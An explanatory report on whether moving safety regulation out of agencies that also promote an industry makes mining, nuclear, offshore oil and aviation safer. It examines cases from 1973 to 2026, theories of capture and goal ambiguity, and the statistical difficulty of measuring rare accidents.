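# Does Separating Promotion from Safety Regulation Make Industries Safer?

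## What it means to separate promotion from safety regulation

Governments usually want a hazardous industry to grow, because coal mines, reactors, oil fields and airlines bring energy, revenue and jobs, but they also want it not to kill its workers or neighbours. For much of the twentieth century, some governments made one agency responsible for both promotion and safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission, for example, sponsored the development of civil reactors and also decided whether a reactor was safe enough to run. Structural separation means moving safety regulation into a different agency or ministry from the one that promotes the industry.

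The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member state to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy (Centre for International Law, *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 1994). Separation has also been something of a reflex after disasters. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise their regulators, found that breaking up the responsible agency was the consensus reform after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010 and the Japanese nuclear disaster of 2011, and to a lesser extent after the US financial crisis.

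It is hard to tell whether separating promotion from safety regulation makes an industry safer, because legislators and ministers mostly split agencies after a disaster, when they are also writing new rules and finding new money. Those other changes are confounders, since they could also have made the industry safer. *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, a US Department of the Interior order of July 2026, lists what the department had tightened since the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig: well control requirements, blowout preventer standards, mandatory safety management systems, inspection capacity and independent third-party checks. So if offshore drilling did become safer after the split of 2011, the cause might be the new safety agency, the stricter blowout preventer standards, or the drilling companies' fear after the explosion.

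The same order merged the offshore agencies again and left all those rules in force. Because the rules stayed the same, they don't confound the effects of the merger, but other changes might. In the letter in EIN Presswire's *Ranking Members Heinrich and Huffman Lead Call for Investigation*, lawmakers pointed out that the department was losing staff and facing budget cuts at the same time.

### Promotional functions and combined regulators

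A promotional function is a public duty to develop an industry by leasing it land or seabed, funding its research, marketing its product, or raising revenue from it. An agency that both promotes an industry and regulates its safety is a combined regulator. The US Bureau of Land Management is one because it leases public land to oil and gas companies and regulates their production on that land.

People disagree about whether collecting revenue counts as promotion. An agency that collects royalties has a reason to want more production, but a royalty auditor does not approve wells and may never meet anyone who does. In 2026 the Interior Department kept royalty collection in a separate office to avoid conflicts of interest, but it put leasing and safety back together and described any conflict between those two as merely "perceived". In 2011 the department's officials had considered that conflict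 real.

Whether promotion and safety regulation count as separate also depends on how far up the hierarchy one looks. Carrigan and Poole note that almost every ministry is broad enough to have aims that compete with its regulatory ones, and a president or prime minister is always responsible for both growth and safety. Separation is therefore a matter of degree.

### Degrees of separation

One way to rank degrees of separation is by the lowest official with authority over both the promoters and the safety inspectors.

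When legislators change only the wording of the statute, the agency loses its written duty to promote the industry but keeps its head, staff and offices, and everyone reports to the same boss as before. The change can still matter, because staff and courts read statutes.

When promotion and safety regulation are in different divisions of one agency, only the agency's head or officials just below oversee both. The former US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore oil and gas from 1982 to 2010, was partly organised this way. One associate director managed the revenue staff and another managed offshore operations, so only a few senior officials dealt with both, according to Carrigan and Poole. Leasing and safety, however, were both on the offshore side. Managers can deepen the separation without changing the organisation chart by housing the two groups in different cities, hiring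 from different professions, or running separate computer systems.

When promotion and safety regulation sit in separate agencies within the same ministry, they still share a superior, but it is the minister or a deputy instead of an agency head. When the U.S. Interior Department split up its offshore energy work, the new leasing and safety bureaus both answered to one assistant secretary, while the royalty office answered to another. Even after the split, leasing was therefore closer to safety in the chain of command than to revenue collection.

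When promotion and safety regulation are in different ministries, they come under a common authority only in the cabinet. A minister who wants more oil can no longer instruct the inspectors and has to persuade a colleague who has no oil targets to meet.

An independent commission goes further, at least on paper. Carrigan and Poole list the usual legal devices: several commissioners instead of one head, fixed terms, a balance of parties, removal by politicians only for good cause, and sometimes income from fees so that the commission need not ask the legislature for money. These devices protect a regulator from politicians, but they don't separate it from promotion. The Atomic Energy Commission was an independent commission, yet it was the standard example of a regulator that also promoted its industry. An inspectorate with no promotional duties, meanwhile, can still take orders from a minister.

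The nuclear treaty does not require any particular one of these degrees of separation. It requires a separation of *functions*, and a government can argue that separate divisions within one ministry meet this requirement. Japan was a party to the treaty throughout the period when its nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

### The cases

Between 1973 and 2012, three governments made seven such changes in six industries, and in 2026 one of those governments largely undid its own. This report counts US departments as ministries.

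| Case | Old body | New body | Degree of separation | Triggering event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mining, 1973 | Bureau of Mines (Interior) | Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration (Interior) | New agency, same ministry | Criticism of the Bureau's double role, sharpened by the Sunshine mine fire of 1972 (91 deaths) |
| US mining, 1978 | Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration (Interior) | Mine Safety and Health Administration (Labor) | Different ministry | Scotia mine explosions, 1976 (26 deaths) |
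| US nuclear, 1975 | Atomic Energy Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission for safety; Energy Research and Development Administration for promotion | Independent commission | No single accident; disputes over reactor safety, and the 1973 oil crisis |
| UK offshore, 1991 | Department of Energy | Health and Safety Executive | Different ministry | Piper Alpha platform fire, 1988 (167 deaths) |
| US aviation, 1996 | Federal Aviation Administration | The same agency | Wording of the statute only | ValuJet Flight 592 crash, 1996 (110 deaths) |
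| US offshore, 2010–11 | Minerals Management Service (Interior) | Separate bodies for safety, leasing and revenue (all Interior) | New agencies, same ministry | Deepwater Horizon explosion, 2010 (11 deaths) |
| US offshore, 2026 | The safety and leasing bureaus | Marine Minerals Administration (Interior) | Reversed: one agency again, with revenue still apart | No accident; a drive for efficiency and more production |
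| Japanese nuclear, 2012 | Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry) | Nuclear Regulation Authority | Independent commission, attached to the environment ministry | Fukushima Daiichi accident, 2011 |

Some of the changes listed under a single date took much longer. The American offshore split ran from May 2010 to October 2011, and for part of that time an interim bureau handled both leasing and safety. The reversal is also unfinished. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reported that the Interior secretary signed the order in July. The order gives the new agency's director nine months to settle its structure.

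### Independence on paper and in practice

An organisation chart shows a regulator's formal independence, meaning its independence in law. The evidence of its practical independence is who approves its budget, where its senior staff come from and go to, and whether it ever refuses something the government badly wants.

*The independence of regulatory authorities*, a study of European regulators, shows that some are independent in law but not in practice, and others in practice but not in law. Faisal Naru and William Below, who worked on regulation at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries, write in The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one in a separate body, though they give no example. The evidence is firmer for central banks, which economists have studied for longer. In developing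 countries, according to research that Carrigan and Poole cite, how often a central bank's governor changes is a better guide to its independence than any clause in its charter.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has set fairly concrete tests of separation for nuclear regulators. The IAEA accepts that no regulator can be absolutely independent of the government that funds it, and asks instead for "effective independence" in safety decisions. The parts of government that promote nuclear technology should not decide or approve the regulator's budget. Industry fees may fund the regulator, but its budget should not depend on fines. The regulator also needs enough expert staff of its own to check what companies submit instead of relying on their word. Moving an agency to a new ministry does not guarantee that it meets any of these tests.

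Many regulators seem to fall short of independence in practice. In an OECD survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries, 88% received their budgets one year at a time, which gives the government a yearly chance to apply pressure, and over half placed no restrictions on the jobs professional staff could hold before or after their service. Legal independence is much more common than these results might suggest. By the OECD's count, 87% of energy regulators in member countries are independent, compared with 50% in air transport. Most of these bodies regulate prices and market access, so the figures are only a rough guide to safety agencies.

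### Capture and goal ambiguity

The usual explanation for why a combined regulator might do the safety job badly is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss complained that people allege capture without establishing what caused what. They proposed a stricter definition, which appears in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. Regulation must be directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself", so an inspectorate that is merely lazy or underfunded does not qualify.

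"Public interest" is the weak point in this definition, as Carpenter admitted in ProMarket. He suggested inferring the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed. But if a statute requires an agency to develop an industry as well as regulate its safety, an official who hurries a permit through may be following the law without having been captured. Any fault would then lie with the legislators who gave the agency both jobs.

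Those legislators create goal ambiguity, which is uncertainty among an agency's staff about which of its aims comes first. It can arise without pressure from industry. Carrigan and Poole give the example of the US Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had to find and remove illegal immigrants and also ease the entry of foreign farm workers. Researchers found low morale among its staff. Separation addresses goal ambiguity directly, because each new agency has fewer aims, but it addresses capture only indirectly, since an industry can also win over an agency that does nothing but regulate.

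### What would count as evidence

The most direct measure of safety is the number of accidents and deaths per unit of exposure, meaning the amount of dangerous activity, such as hours worked, flights flown or years of reactor operation. Raw counts mislead when an industry grows or shrinks. If deaths fall from 10 to 5 while the workforce falls from 50,000 to 20,000, the risk to each worker rises by a quarter, from 20 to 25 deaths per 100,000. A coal industry that buys bigger machines will show fewer deaths per ton even if an hour underground is just as dangerous as before, so deaths per hour worked better measure a miner's risk.

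Major accidents are too rare to count in this way, and ordinary injury rates are a poor substitute, because falls and crushed hands have different causes from blowouts. Researchers therefore use precursor events, which are lesser failures, such as a gas leak or an emergency reactor shutdown, that can lead to a major accident and happen often enough to count. American nuclear regulators track unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, which is roughly a year's running. But an emergency shutdown, though a sign of trouble, also shows that a safety system worked. Companies also report most precursors themselves (the nuclear treaty requires licence holders to do so), so a stricter regulator may get more reports even if the industry has not become more dangerous.

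Inspections and penalties are the easiest data to find and the easiest to misread, because they measure the regulator's activity rather than safety. In 2025 the Interior Department carried out about 11,980 inspections of offshore oil and gas structures. It oversees nearly 1,300 structures, so that is an average of about nine inspections each, but the count doesn't show how many hazards the inspectors found or missed.

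For penalties the trouble is worse, because even the direction is ambiguous. Write the number of violations that inspectors record as

$$C = V \times d$$

where $V$ is the number of violations that exist and $d$ is the share that inspectors find. Suppose an industry has 1,000 violations and inspectors find 20% of them, so that $C$ is 200. If a tougher agency doubles its detection rate to 40% and companies respond by cutting violations to 600, $C$ rises to 240 and the industry is safer. If the agency grows lax instead, finding 10% of 1,500 violations, $C$ drops to 150 and the industry is more dangerous. Total fines add another unknown, the average size of a fine, which a legislature can raise overnight.

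An agency's activity can also change for reasons that have little to do with conditions in the industry. Carrigan and Poole describe how litigation by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, fell almost immediately after President Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel in 1981 and rose just as abruptly when the counsel left. Employers are unlikely to have discriminated less during exactly that period.

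Activity data are still useful, though they cannot replace data on deaths. A split is supposed to work by changing what the regulator does, so if inspections, penalties and refusals look the same before and after, it is hard to credit the split with a fall in deaths.

Comparing countries or industries by their number of government inspections can also mislead, because some regulators do much of their work without inspectors, and the count leaves out nearly all of that work. Operators of British offshore installations must submit a safety case, a documented argument that the installation is acceptably safe, and the regulator spends much of its effort judging that argument. The US Federal Aviation Administration relies heavily on aircraft makers' own employees to make safety findings on its behalf.

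## The case that separation makes industries safer

The best argument for separation is that even honest officials will neglect safety if their agency also has to expand production. The legal scholar Eric Biber made a general version of this argument in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argued that agencies keep underperforming on any goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with a more measurable one, and that this can happen even when no interest group has captured the agency. In a hazardous industry, output is the easier goal to measure, because officials can count barrels, tons or megawatts every month but can't count the explosions that didn't happen.

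Biber was writing about agencies in general and treated splitting them as one remedy among several, but his theory helps explain four ways a promotional duty could weaken safety work. Each implies a change that should follow a split. Stating these predictions before looking at any data matters because almost any improvement after a disaster can look like a result of the split in hindsight.

### Leaders trade one goal against the other

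The head of a combined regulator may have to decide whether to delay a drilling permit for a month while engineers check the well design. The law requires her both to develop the oil field and to keep it safe, but usually doesn't specify how much of one goal to give up for the other. The head of a safety-only agency still has to weigh cost against risk, but she has no production target to meet.

Separation can't remove every conflict of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration, one of Biber's examples, must make sure that new drugs are safe and also review them promptly. Both goals affect the same decision, so splitting them between two agencies would only make the agencies argue over it. The evidence on agencies in general is also mixed. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that US agencies with more programmes perform worse, while the formal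 model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) implies that combining competing missions in one agency can still be better when the tasks need coordination.

If leaders trade safety for output, a new separate safety agency should refuse or delay more of the projects the promoting ministry wants and order companies to stop work more often. The timing of enforcement gives a sharper test. Naru and Below warned in The Regulatory Review that a regulator is most vulnerable when several events coincide, such as an election, a rise in the oil price and a change of agency head. A combined regulator, unlike a separate one, should go easier on companies at such times, so the link between high oil prices and lenient enforcement should weaken after a split.

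Moving safety regulation to a different ministry should change enforcement more than splitting the agency within the same ministry. If the safety and leasing agencies still answer to one minister, that minister can trade safety for leasing, as the head of the combined agency could.

### Budgets and praise follow output

Biber argued that because politicians have so little information about hard-to-measure goals, "there will be fewer rewards to agencies for any success on those goals" (quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide*, 2008).

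An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that delaying a well costs the government \$20 million in revenue and halves the risk of a blowout, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. If a blowout would cost \$40 billion, the delay is worth

$$\left(\frac{1}{500}-\frac{1}{1000}\right)\times \$40\text{ billion} = \$40\text{ million}$$

which is twice what it costs. But 999 times in 1,000 the delay makes no difference to whether the well blows out, and then all the official who ordered it can show the treasury is a \$20 million hole. An official who lets drilling go ahead will look like the better manager in almost every year of his career.

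On this account, a combined regulator's spending on inspectors should lag behind the industry's growth, because leasing brings in the money and the praise. After a split, the number of inspectors per mine or platform should rise and stay up. A rise in the first two years could have other causes, because legislators tend to find money after a disaster whether or not they reorganise the regulator. If the extra inspectors are still there ten years later, when the accident is no longer in the news, the split is a more plausible cause.

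A weakness in this part of the case is that separation doesn't make prevented accidents more visible. The new safety agency still has to justify its funding by accidents that didn't happen, and it may get less than before because it no longer brings in revenue. Biber would reply that an agency with a different mission may be more eager to find ways of measuring the neglected goal. If he is right, a new safety agency should soon publish better counts of precursor events, though the counts may rise at first.

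### Careers run through the promotional side

Biber thinks an agency's history and its need to recruit and keep people who care about its work tie its staff to its main mission. He studies the US Forest Service, which some observers accused of putting timber production ahead of its other duties. A combined regulator raises a similar worry. A safety engineer's next promotion may depend on managers who built their reputations in leasing or reactor development, and she can feel that pressure without being threatened because she sees who gets promoted.

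If separation changes the careers of safety regulators, personnel records should show it. Before a split, people from the promotional side should hold many of the senior safety posts, and ambitious inspectors should be leaving inspection to advance. Afterwards, the safety agency should promote from within and hire from outside the promotional side, and few of its staff should return there.

This explanation also predicts that enforcement will toughen gradually as the old staff retire, because a new agency starts with mostly the same inspectors, who have the same habits. If the main problem was instead the trade-offs made by the agency's head, a new head could toughen enforcement within months. A sudden jump in penalties just after a disaster is therefore poor evidence that careers were to blame. Separation also does not remove the influence of the jobs that inspectors hope to get in the industry.

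### Objections stay inside the agency

When an engineer in a combined agency objects to a project, a senior manager can overrule him in a meeting, and outsiders may never learn that they disagreed. If the engineer works for a separate safety agency, his objection has to go to another organisation, usually in writing, so legislators, journalists and courts have a better chance of finding it.

Biber describes a weak and a strong version of this arrangement. In the weak version, which he calls "agency as lobbyist", the second agency can only comment. Its comments have little or no legal force and work by persuasion or political embarrassment. In the strong version, "agency as regulator", the second agency can block the decision. For example, the Endangered Species Act requires US agencies to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to make sure their actions do not drive a species to extinction,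 and private citizens can sue agencies that don't comply. The strong version puts more pressure on the deciding agency but also produces more litigation and delay.

In the strong version of separation, the safety regulator can refuse a licence. After a split, there should be more public refusals, more lawsuits, and more ministers openly criticizing or overruling the regulator. If the ministry and its former inspectors have no conflicts, the split has probably not changed much.

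This is hard to compare with the period before the split, because what happened inside the old agency is mostly hidden. A combined agency with no recorded objections may have had none, or may have suppressed dozens. Accident inquiries sometimes uncover internal memos, but only at agencies that have had an accident, so they don't show how often other combined agencies listened to their engineers and made the right decision.

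### How separation became official doctrine

By the time of the American offshore split, separation was already an international norm, at least for nuclear power. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in June 1994, requires "effective separation" between the regulator and any body concerned with the promotion or "utilization" of nuclear energy (Article 8, in the text published by the Centre for International Law). The rule therefore goes further than banning agencies that both promote and regulate, because it also separates the regulator from a state-owned power company that runs reactors.

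The treaty contains no evidence for this rule. Its preamble has ten clauses, on subjects such as safety culture and accidents that cross borders, and none explains why regulators should be separate. Enforcement is also light. The drafters called the treaty an "incentive Convention", and the main incentive is that each government must report on what it has done and let the others question it, at meetings no more than three years apart.

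The IAEA made independence one of its basic principles. Principle 2 of its Fundamental Safety Principles, as quoted in the IAEA's *Establishing the Infrastructure for Radiation Safety*, calls for a legal framework for safety "including an independent regulatory body". The IAEA's *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* opens by citing Principle 2, rather than any record of accidents, as the reason a regulator should be independent. Before the IAEA published the Fundamental Safety Principles, an advisory group recommended in *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2003) that governments write the principles of independence into law and that regulators follow them up through routine quality checks.

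The IAEA's peer reviewers now also look for independence in regulators. The review of the United Kingdom by the IAEA (2024) has a section on the regulator's establishment and independence. Reviewers have examined the IAEA itself, which both promotes nuclear technology and sets safety standards. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*, they judged the agency's regulatory programme well established but advised it to consider formalising the arrangements that keep its regulators independent.

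The European Union's legislators justified separation in the preamble to *Directive 2013/30/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), on offshore oil and gas, by writing that "experience gained from major accidents shows clearly" that it can prevent conflicts of interest. They didn't say which accidents showed this, although an earlier paragraph names the 2010 Gulf of Mexico accident as having prompted a review of policy. They also didn't compare countries that had separated the two jobs with countries that had not. Fewer conflicts of interest might lead to fewer accidents, but the legislators claimed only that separation can prevent conflicts of interest.

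The directive's second chapter, *Prevention of Major Accidents Relating to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, requires the safety authority to be independent of the state's work on economic development, licensing and revenue collection. European law therefore treats revenue collection as conflicting with safety regulation, a point still disputed in the United States. A country must also publish its reasons for organising its regulator as it has. A separate article requires the authority to act independently of policies unrelated to its duties.

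A country with fewer than six normally staffed installations may keep the functions together if it still prevents conflicts of interest. The legislators reasoned that complete separation might be "disproportionate" where there is little offshore activity. But a gas leak is as dangerous to a worker on one of five platforms as to a worker on one of two hundred. The exemption therefore makes sense only if separation has real drawbacks and a combined regulator can keep workers acceptably safe in some other way, which is a more modest position than the phrase "shows clearly" suggests.

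All three sets of rules combine separation with other requirements. The nuclear treaty requires a regulator with adequate authority, competence, money and staff, the IAEA's guide calls for one that is "fully resourced and technically competent", and the European directive requires adequate people and funds. These requirements are sensible, but they are confounders that make the effect of separation harder to test.

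### Does independence go with better safety results?

The OECD has probably done more than anyone to catalogue how independent regulators are. It collected data on the formal independence of regulators in 33 countries, then surveyed 48 regulators. Naru and Below introduced the work by citing the Deepwater Horizon spill and the 2008 financial crisis as disasters that better oversight could have prevented. They concluded that the best way to prevent future regulatory failures is governance that fosters a culture of independence.

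The OECD's data measure how independent regulators are. Finding out whether independence saves lives would require comparing those data with deaths or precursor events in the regulated industries. Naru and Below describe independence as a means to good performance, so their argument needs this comparison, but they don't report one.

Economists have tested the effects of independent regulators statistically, but mainly in markets such as telecoms and electricity. *Evaluating regulatory reform of network industries* (2018), a survey of this research, traces the method to studies of central banks. Many of the studies use a variable that records only whether a separate regulator exists, which can't distinguish a well-funded regulator from one that is independent mostly on paper. They also often analyse this variable in combination with privatisation or the opening of a market to competitors.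 Central banks were convenient to study first because inflation figures come out every month, whereas a safety regulator may go thirty years without comparable evidence of its performance.

The OECD work that comes closest to safety is *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024), a study by its Nuclear Energy Agency. Researchers held nearly 50 interviews with experienced staff of regulators and nuclear operators in 13 countries. They found that each side shapes the other's safety culture, and that interviewees saw the best results where the two sides were open with each other and cooperated. The study did not test separation, because it did not compare regulators inside promoting ministries with regulators outside them. It also relied on practitioners' judgement and did not measure accidents.

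The study's foreword complicates the predictions, though. In it, William Magwood, the agency's director-general, asks whether operators will stop proposing safety improvements if approval is too hard to get. A newly independent regulator may be tempted to prove its independence by refusing more proposals. The extra refusals would show that the split had changed the regulator's behaviour, but some of them could make plants less safe.

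### Preventing disasters and earning trust

Some of the best-known arguments for separation are about public trust. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *The Economist* (2021), a summary of an article in that magazine, applies this argument to nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany ordered its reactors phased out and China paused its building programme. The magazine thought these reactions were mistaken, because well-regulated nuclear power is safe and the climate needs it. But it argued that the public and governments will accept nuclear power only if they trust the regulator, which requires the regulator to be independent. The magazine approved of Japan's new regulator making it harder to reopen idle plants than the government would have liked.

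Separation should appeal to promoters as well as their critics. If a regulator never refuses anything, its approval can't reassure a worried neighbour. A ministry that wants more reactors may therefore do better in the long run with a regulator it can't control, even if it loses some projects.

But a split could increase trust without preventing accidents. If a government gives its inspectors a new name and building but changes nothing else, reassured locals might stop opposing a badly run plant, and safety may decline. A regulator can also improve a great deal without convincing people who remember the disaster.

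Evidence for the claim about trust would include opinion polls from before and after a split, and whether communities accept a plant once the separate regulator has approved it. The claim about disasters needs accident data that show whether any improvement began with the split or earlier.

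## The case that new rules, money and accidents explain the improvement

Even if accident rates fall after a government moves safety regulation out of the agency that promotes an industry, a sceptic can argue that the split had little to do with it. On this view, stricter rules, more inspectors, heavier fines, better equipment and fear after a disaster would make an industry safer whoever employed the inspectors.

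A disaster that leads to a split usually leads to these other changes too, which makes this view hard to dismiss. In a chapter summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*, Carrigan and the law professor Cary Coglianese argue that critics and lawmakers typically turn to regulation first after a national disaster.

### Other causes that could lower the accident rate

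A government can tighten its rules without reorganising its agencies. After a series of major pipeline failures in the 1990s, the same US pipeline regulator that had written the older, narrower rules began to require companies to find and repair defects wherever a leak could seriously harm people or the environment. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, it is hard to tell whether the new requirement reduced the risk.

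Money matters because a rule's effect depends on the people who check compliance. For local gas networks, the US pipeline regulator relies on state inspectors, who use an 11-page form with about 50 mostly yes-or-no questions. For the big interstate gas lines, it gives its own auditors a 132-page manual and expects them to interview staff and judge whether a company's programme works. The committee thought the local form was shorter partly because the local rules are simpler and partly because some states lack the expertise for a detailed audit. A government that pays for better inspectors may therefore improve safety without changing the rule or the agency.

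Higher fines can also improve safety, whichever ministry collects them. If inspectors catch one violation in ten and the fine is \$5,000, a violation costs a company \$500 on average, so the company may leave a \$2,000 repair undone. If the legislature raises the fine to \$50,000, the average cost rises to \$5,000 and the repair is cheaper.

Technology and company finances can change accident rates even more. The major American freight railways had more than 11,000 accidents in 1978 and 1,867 in 2013, while the miles they ran roughly doubled, so accidents per mile fell by more than 90%. The Mercatus Center's *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, a summary of a study by Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin, credits about 89% of the fall in the accident rate to the Staggers Act of 1980. The Act let railways set most of their own prices and drop unprofitable services more easily. Ellig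 and McLaughlin reason that price controls had left railways too poor to maintain their track. Once the controls were gone, railways could invest in maintenance. They also reorganised their routes and trains, which reduced the dangerous work of switching cars between trains.

The 89% figure is open to doubt. Ellig and McLaughlin measured safety regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "prohibited" in federal rules, which doesn't measure how strictly inspectors enforced them. The Staggers Act also applied to all the railways at once, so its estimated effect may include the effects of other changes after 1980. And the Mercatus Center, where both men worked, favours deregulation. But the sceptic's case doesn't depend on this figure, because the Federal Railroad Administration regulated rail safety for the whole period, so accidents per mile fell by more than 90% without a new safety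 agency.

Fear of another accident may improve safety before new rules or money do. Managers who have seen a competitor's rig burn may check their own wells the same week. But the Transportation Research Board reports evidence that vigilance about safety tends to taper off under every type of regulation. If fear caused most of the improvement after a disaster, the improvement should shrink as people forget, whereas an effect of separation should last about as long as the agencies stay separate.

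Advocates of separation can reply that the split may have produced the new rules and the money. A safety chief with no leases to sell may find it easier to sign an expensive rule. If so, the split worked through the rule, and the two are not competing causes. The question is then whether the rule would have come without the split. In 2006 the combined US offshore regulator proposed that drilling companies set up safety management systems. The government made the rule final in October 2010, about six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and a year before the separate safety bureau opened. So the government may have acted because of the disaster, and it did so before the split was complete. Still, critics of combined regulators could point out that this one left its own proposal unfinished for four years.

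### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing accidents in the years before and after a split leaves open other explanations for any improvement. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, called this kind of comparison very weak and listed such explanations, several of which apply to safety regulators.

**An earlier trend.** Take an industry in which deaths already fall by 4% a year, perhaps because machines improve and the worst sites close. After ten years with no reform at all, deaths will be at

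$$0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$$

of their starting level, or about 34% lower. If the government happened to split the regulator at the start, it could truthfully announce that deaths had fallen by a third since the split.

If deaths actually fell by 45%, they are about 17% lower than the old trend would have left them (0.55 / 0.66 ≈ 0.83). The split, the rules, the money and the fear can together explain at most that 17%. This figure depends on a guess that the old trend would have continued. If the easy improvements had run out and deaths would have fallen by only 2% a year without the reforms, the total fall would have been 18%, and the reforms together could explain a further cut of about a third.

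In 1955 Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths, and the governor, Abraham Ribicoff, began an unusually severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and he announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross looked at several more years of data and found that deaths had often risen or fallen by similar amounts. A record year is usually followed by a less extreme one, so part of the drop would probably have happened anyway. Campbell also noted that the public and press probably shared the governor's alarm, which may have made drivers more careful.

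This problem is worse when a disaster prompts the split. Suppose major accidents happen at random, once in ten years on average, and a government splits its regulator just after one. The ten years before the split contain that accident plus, on average, one more, while the ten years after contain one on average. The decade after the split will therefore have, on average, half as many major accidents as the decade before, even if the split had no effect.

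A new safety agency could look like a failure if it gets more leaks reported. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, he also reformed its record-keeping, and reported petty thefts rose sharply while reported killings hardly changed. Death counts are more reliable than leak counts for comparing safety before and after a reorganisation, because a company will find it harder to leave a death out of the records.

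**Reforms that arrive together.** If a split, a new law and 200 more inspectors all start in the same year, better statistics can't show how much each contributed to a change in the accident rate. A gap between the reforms can help. In American mining, a strict new law came in 1969, four years before the first split. In American nuclear power, the Three Mile Island accident, a partial reactor meltdown, came in 1979, four years after that industry's split.

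### When major accidents are rare

A government may point to the years without a disaster since a split. If major accidents happen at random and come once in ten years on average, the chance of none in $t$ years is

$$P = e^{-t/10}$$

For fifteen years this is $e^{-1.5}$, so the industry has about a 22% chance of fifteen clear years even if the split changed nothing. The government would have to wait about thirty years for that chance to fall to 5%, the conventional threshold in statistics.

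| Years without a major accident | Chance if the split changed nothing | Chance if the split halved the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 61% |
| 15 | 22% | 47% |
| 20 | 14% | 37% |
| 30 | 5% | 22% |

Waiting thirty years to see whether a major accident happens would not help much, because one probably would even if the split had made the industry safer. If the split halved the risk, there would still be a 78% chance of at least one major accident in those thirty years. There would be a 39% chance of one in the first ten, and newspapers would probably call the split a failure. Over thirty years the industry will also have changed its equipment, its companies and most of its workers, so even a record with no major accidents would be hard to credit to the split.

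The National Academies' committee met the same difficulty when it compared types of safety rule. It did not study who should employ the inspectors, but its conclusions about measurement also apply to separating promotion from regulation. Its Transportation Research Board report says that incident data seldom show changes in the risk of rare disasters. A long period without a disaster can therefore mislead a regulator into thinking that its rules work, while a single catastrophe can wrongly suggest that they have failed. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, many observers presumed that American offshore regulation was working well, and only weeks earlier President Obama had said that technological advances had made offshore drilling significantly safer.

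The committee looked for evidence that requiring companies to have safety management systems reduces risk, and found only a few estimates. Damage claims from chemical plants, for example, fell by 40% in roughly the decade after US workplace safety regulators introduced such a requirement. But these were insurance industry figures with no comparison group, and the researchers who reported them warned against inferring that the rule caused the drop.

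Because major accidents are rare, Norway's offshore safety regulator has tried to estimate their risk from precursor events, such as gas leaks, fires and losses of well control, which it weights by type and combines into one index. The index suggested that the risk had fallen by about half in a decade. The committee pointed out that major accidents were too infrequent to check whether the index was accurate, and that even if it was, nobody knew how much of the fall came from regulation.

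The committee advised regulators without clear accident data to choose rules partly by considering how well they understand the hazards, how much companies differ, and whether they have the staff to enforce the rules. This is sensible advice for regulators who have to decide now, but it means a government can have good reasons for a reform and still be unable to show, decades later, that it worked.

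### What a better test needs

A better test would start with reforms made at different dates in different places. Campbell could learn more about Connecticut's crackdown because neighbouring states had not copied it. Deaths also fell in four comparable states in 1956, which suggests that the weather, safer cars or other shared causes explain some of Connecticut's drop. But Connecticut's deaths kept falling over the next three years, and faster than its neighbours'. Campbell and Ross concluded that the crackdown had some effect beyond the return to average.

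The best study the National Academies' committee found used a similar comparison. Lori Bennear of Duke University compared toxic emissions from more than 30,000 American factories in states that did and did not require companies to plan how to prevent pollution. After allowing for other differences, she estimated that factories in the states with the rule had cut their emissions by about 30% compared with the rest. Six years after a state adopted the rule, though, the improvement was no longer statistically significant, which a study that stopped after three years would have missed.

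The effect of separation is harder to isolate because the splits in this report were national, so each industry usually has only one separation date and no neighbouring state to compare it with. A researcher can compare it with the same industry in another country or with a similar industry instead. Suppose deaths fall 40% in an industry whose regulator was split and 34% in a similar one whose regulator was not. Dividing 0.60 by 0.66 gives 0.91, which leaves a fall of about 9% for the split and anything else that changed only in the first industry. This estimate is less reliable if the two industries differ in other ways. Comparing countries can also hide a real effect, because a disaster in one country can lead others to tighten their own rules.

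An effect would show up sooner in precursor events than in major accidents. If an industry has 200 serious gas leaks a year, chance alone will typically move the count by about 14 in either direction. A split that halved the leaks would be obvious within a year or two, whereas one that halved major accidents might go undetected for decades. But fewer leaks need not mean fewer explosions, and the committee warned that precursor data may not be closely enough related to major accidents to serve as legal targets. The counts also depend on who reports. The US offshore safety bureau, for example, collects near-miss reports through a voluntary and confidential system, so a rising count could mean only that more companies trust it.

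A test also works better if the change is sudden. Campbell warned that with a simple time series, researchers can't distinguish the effects of a gradual reform from other changes over the same years. If separation works through inspectors' careers, its effect should appear slowly, as the old staff retire, so even a real effect could be indistinguishable from a trend.

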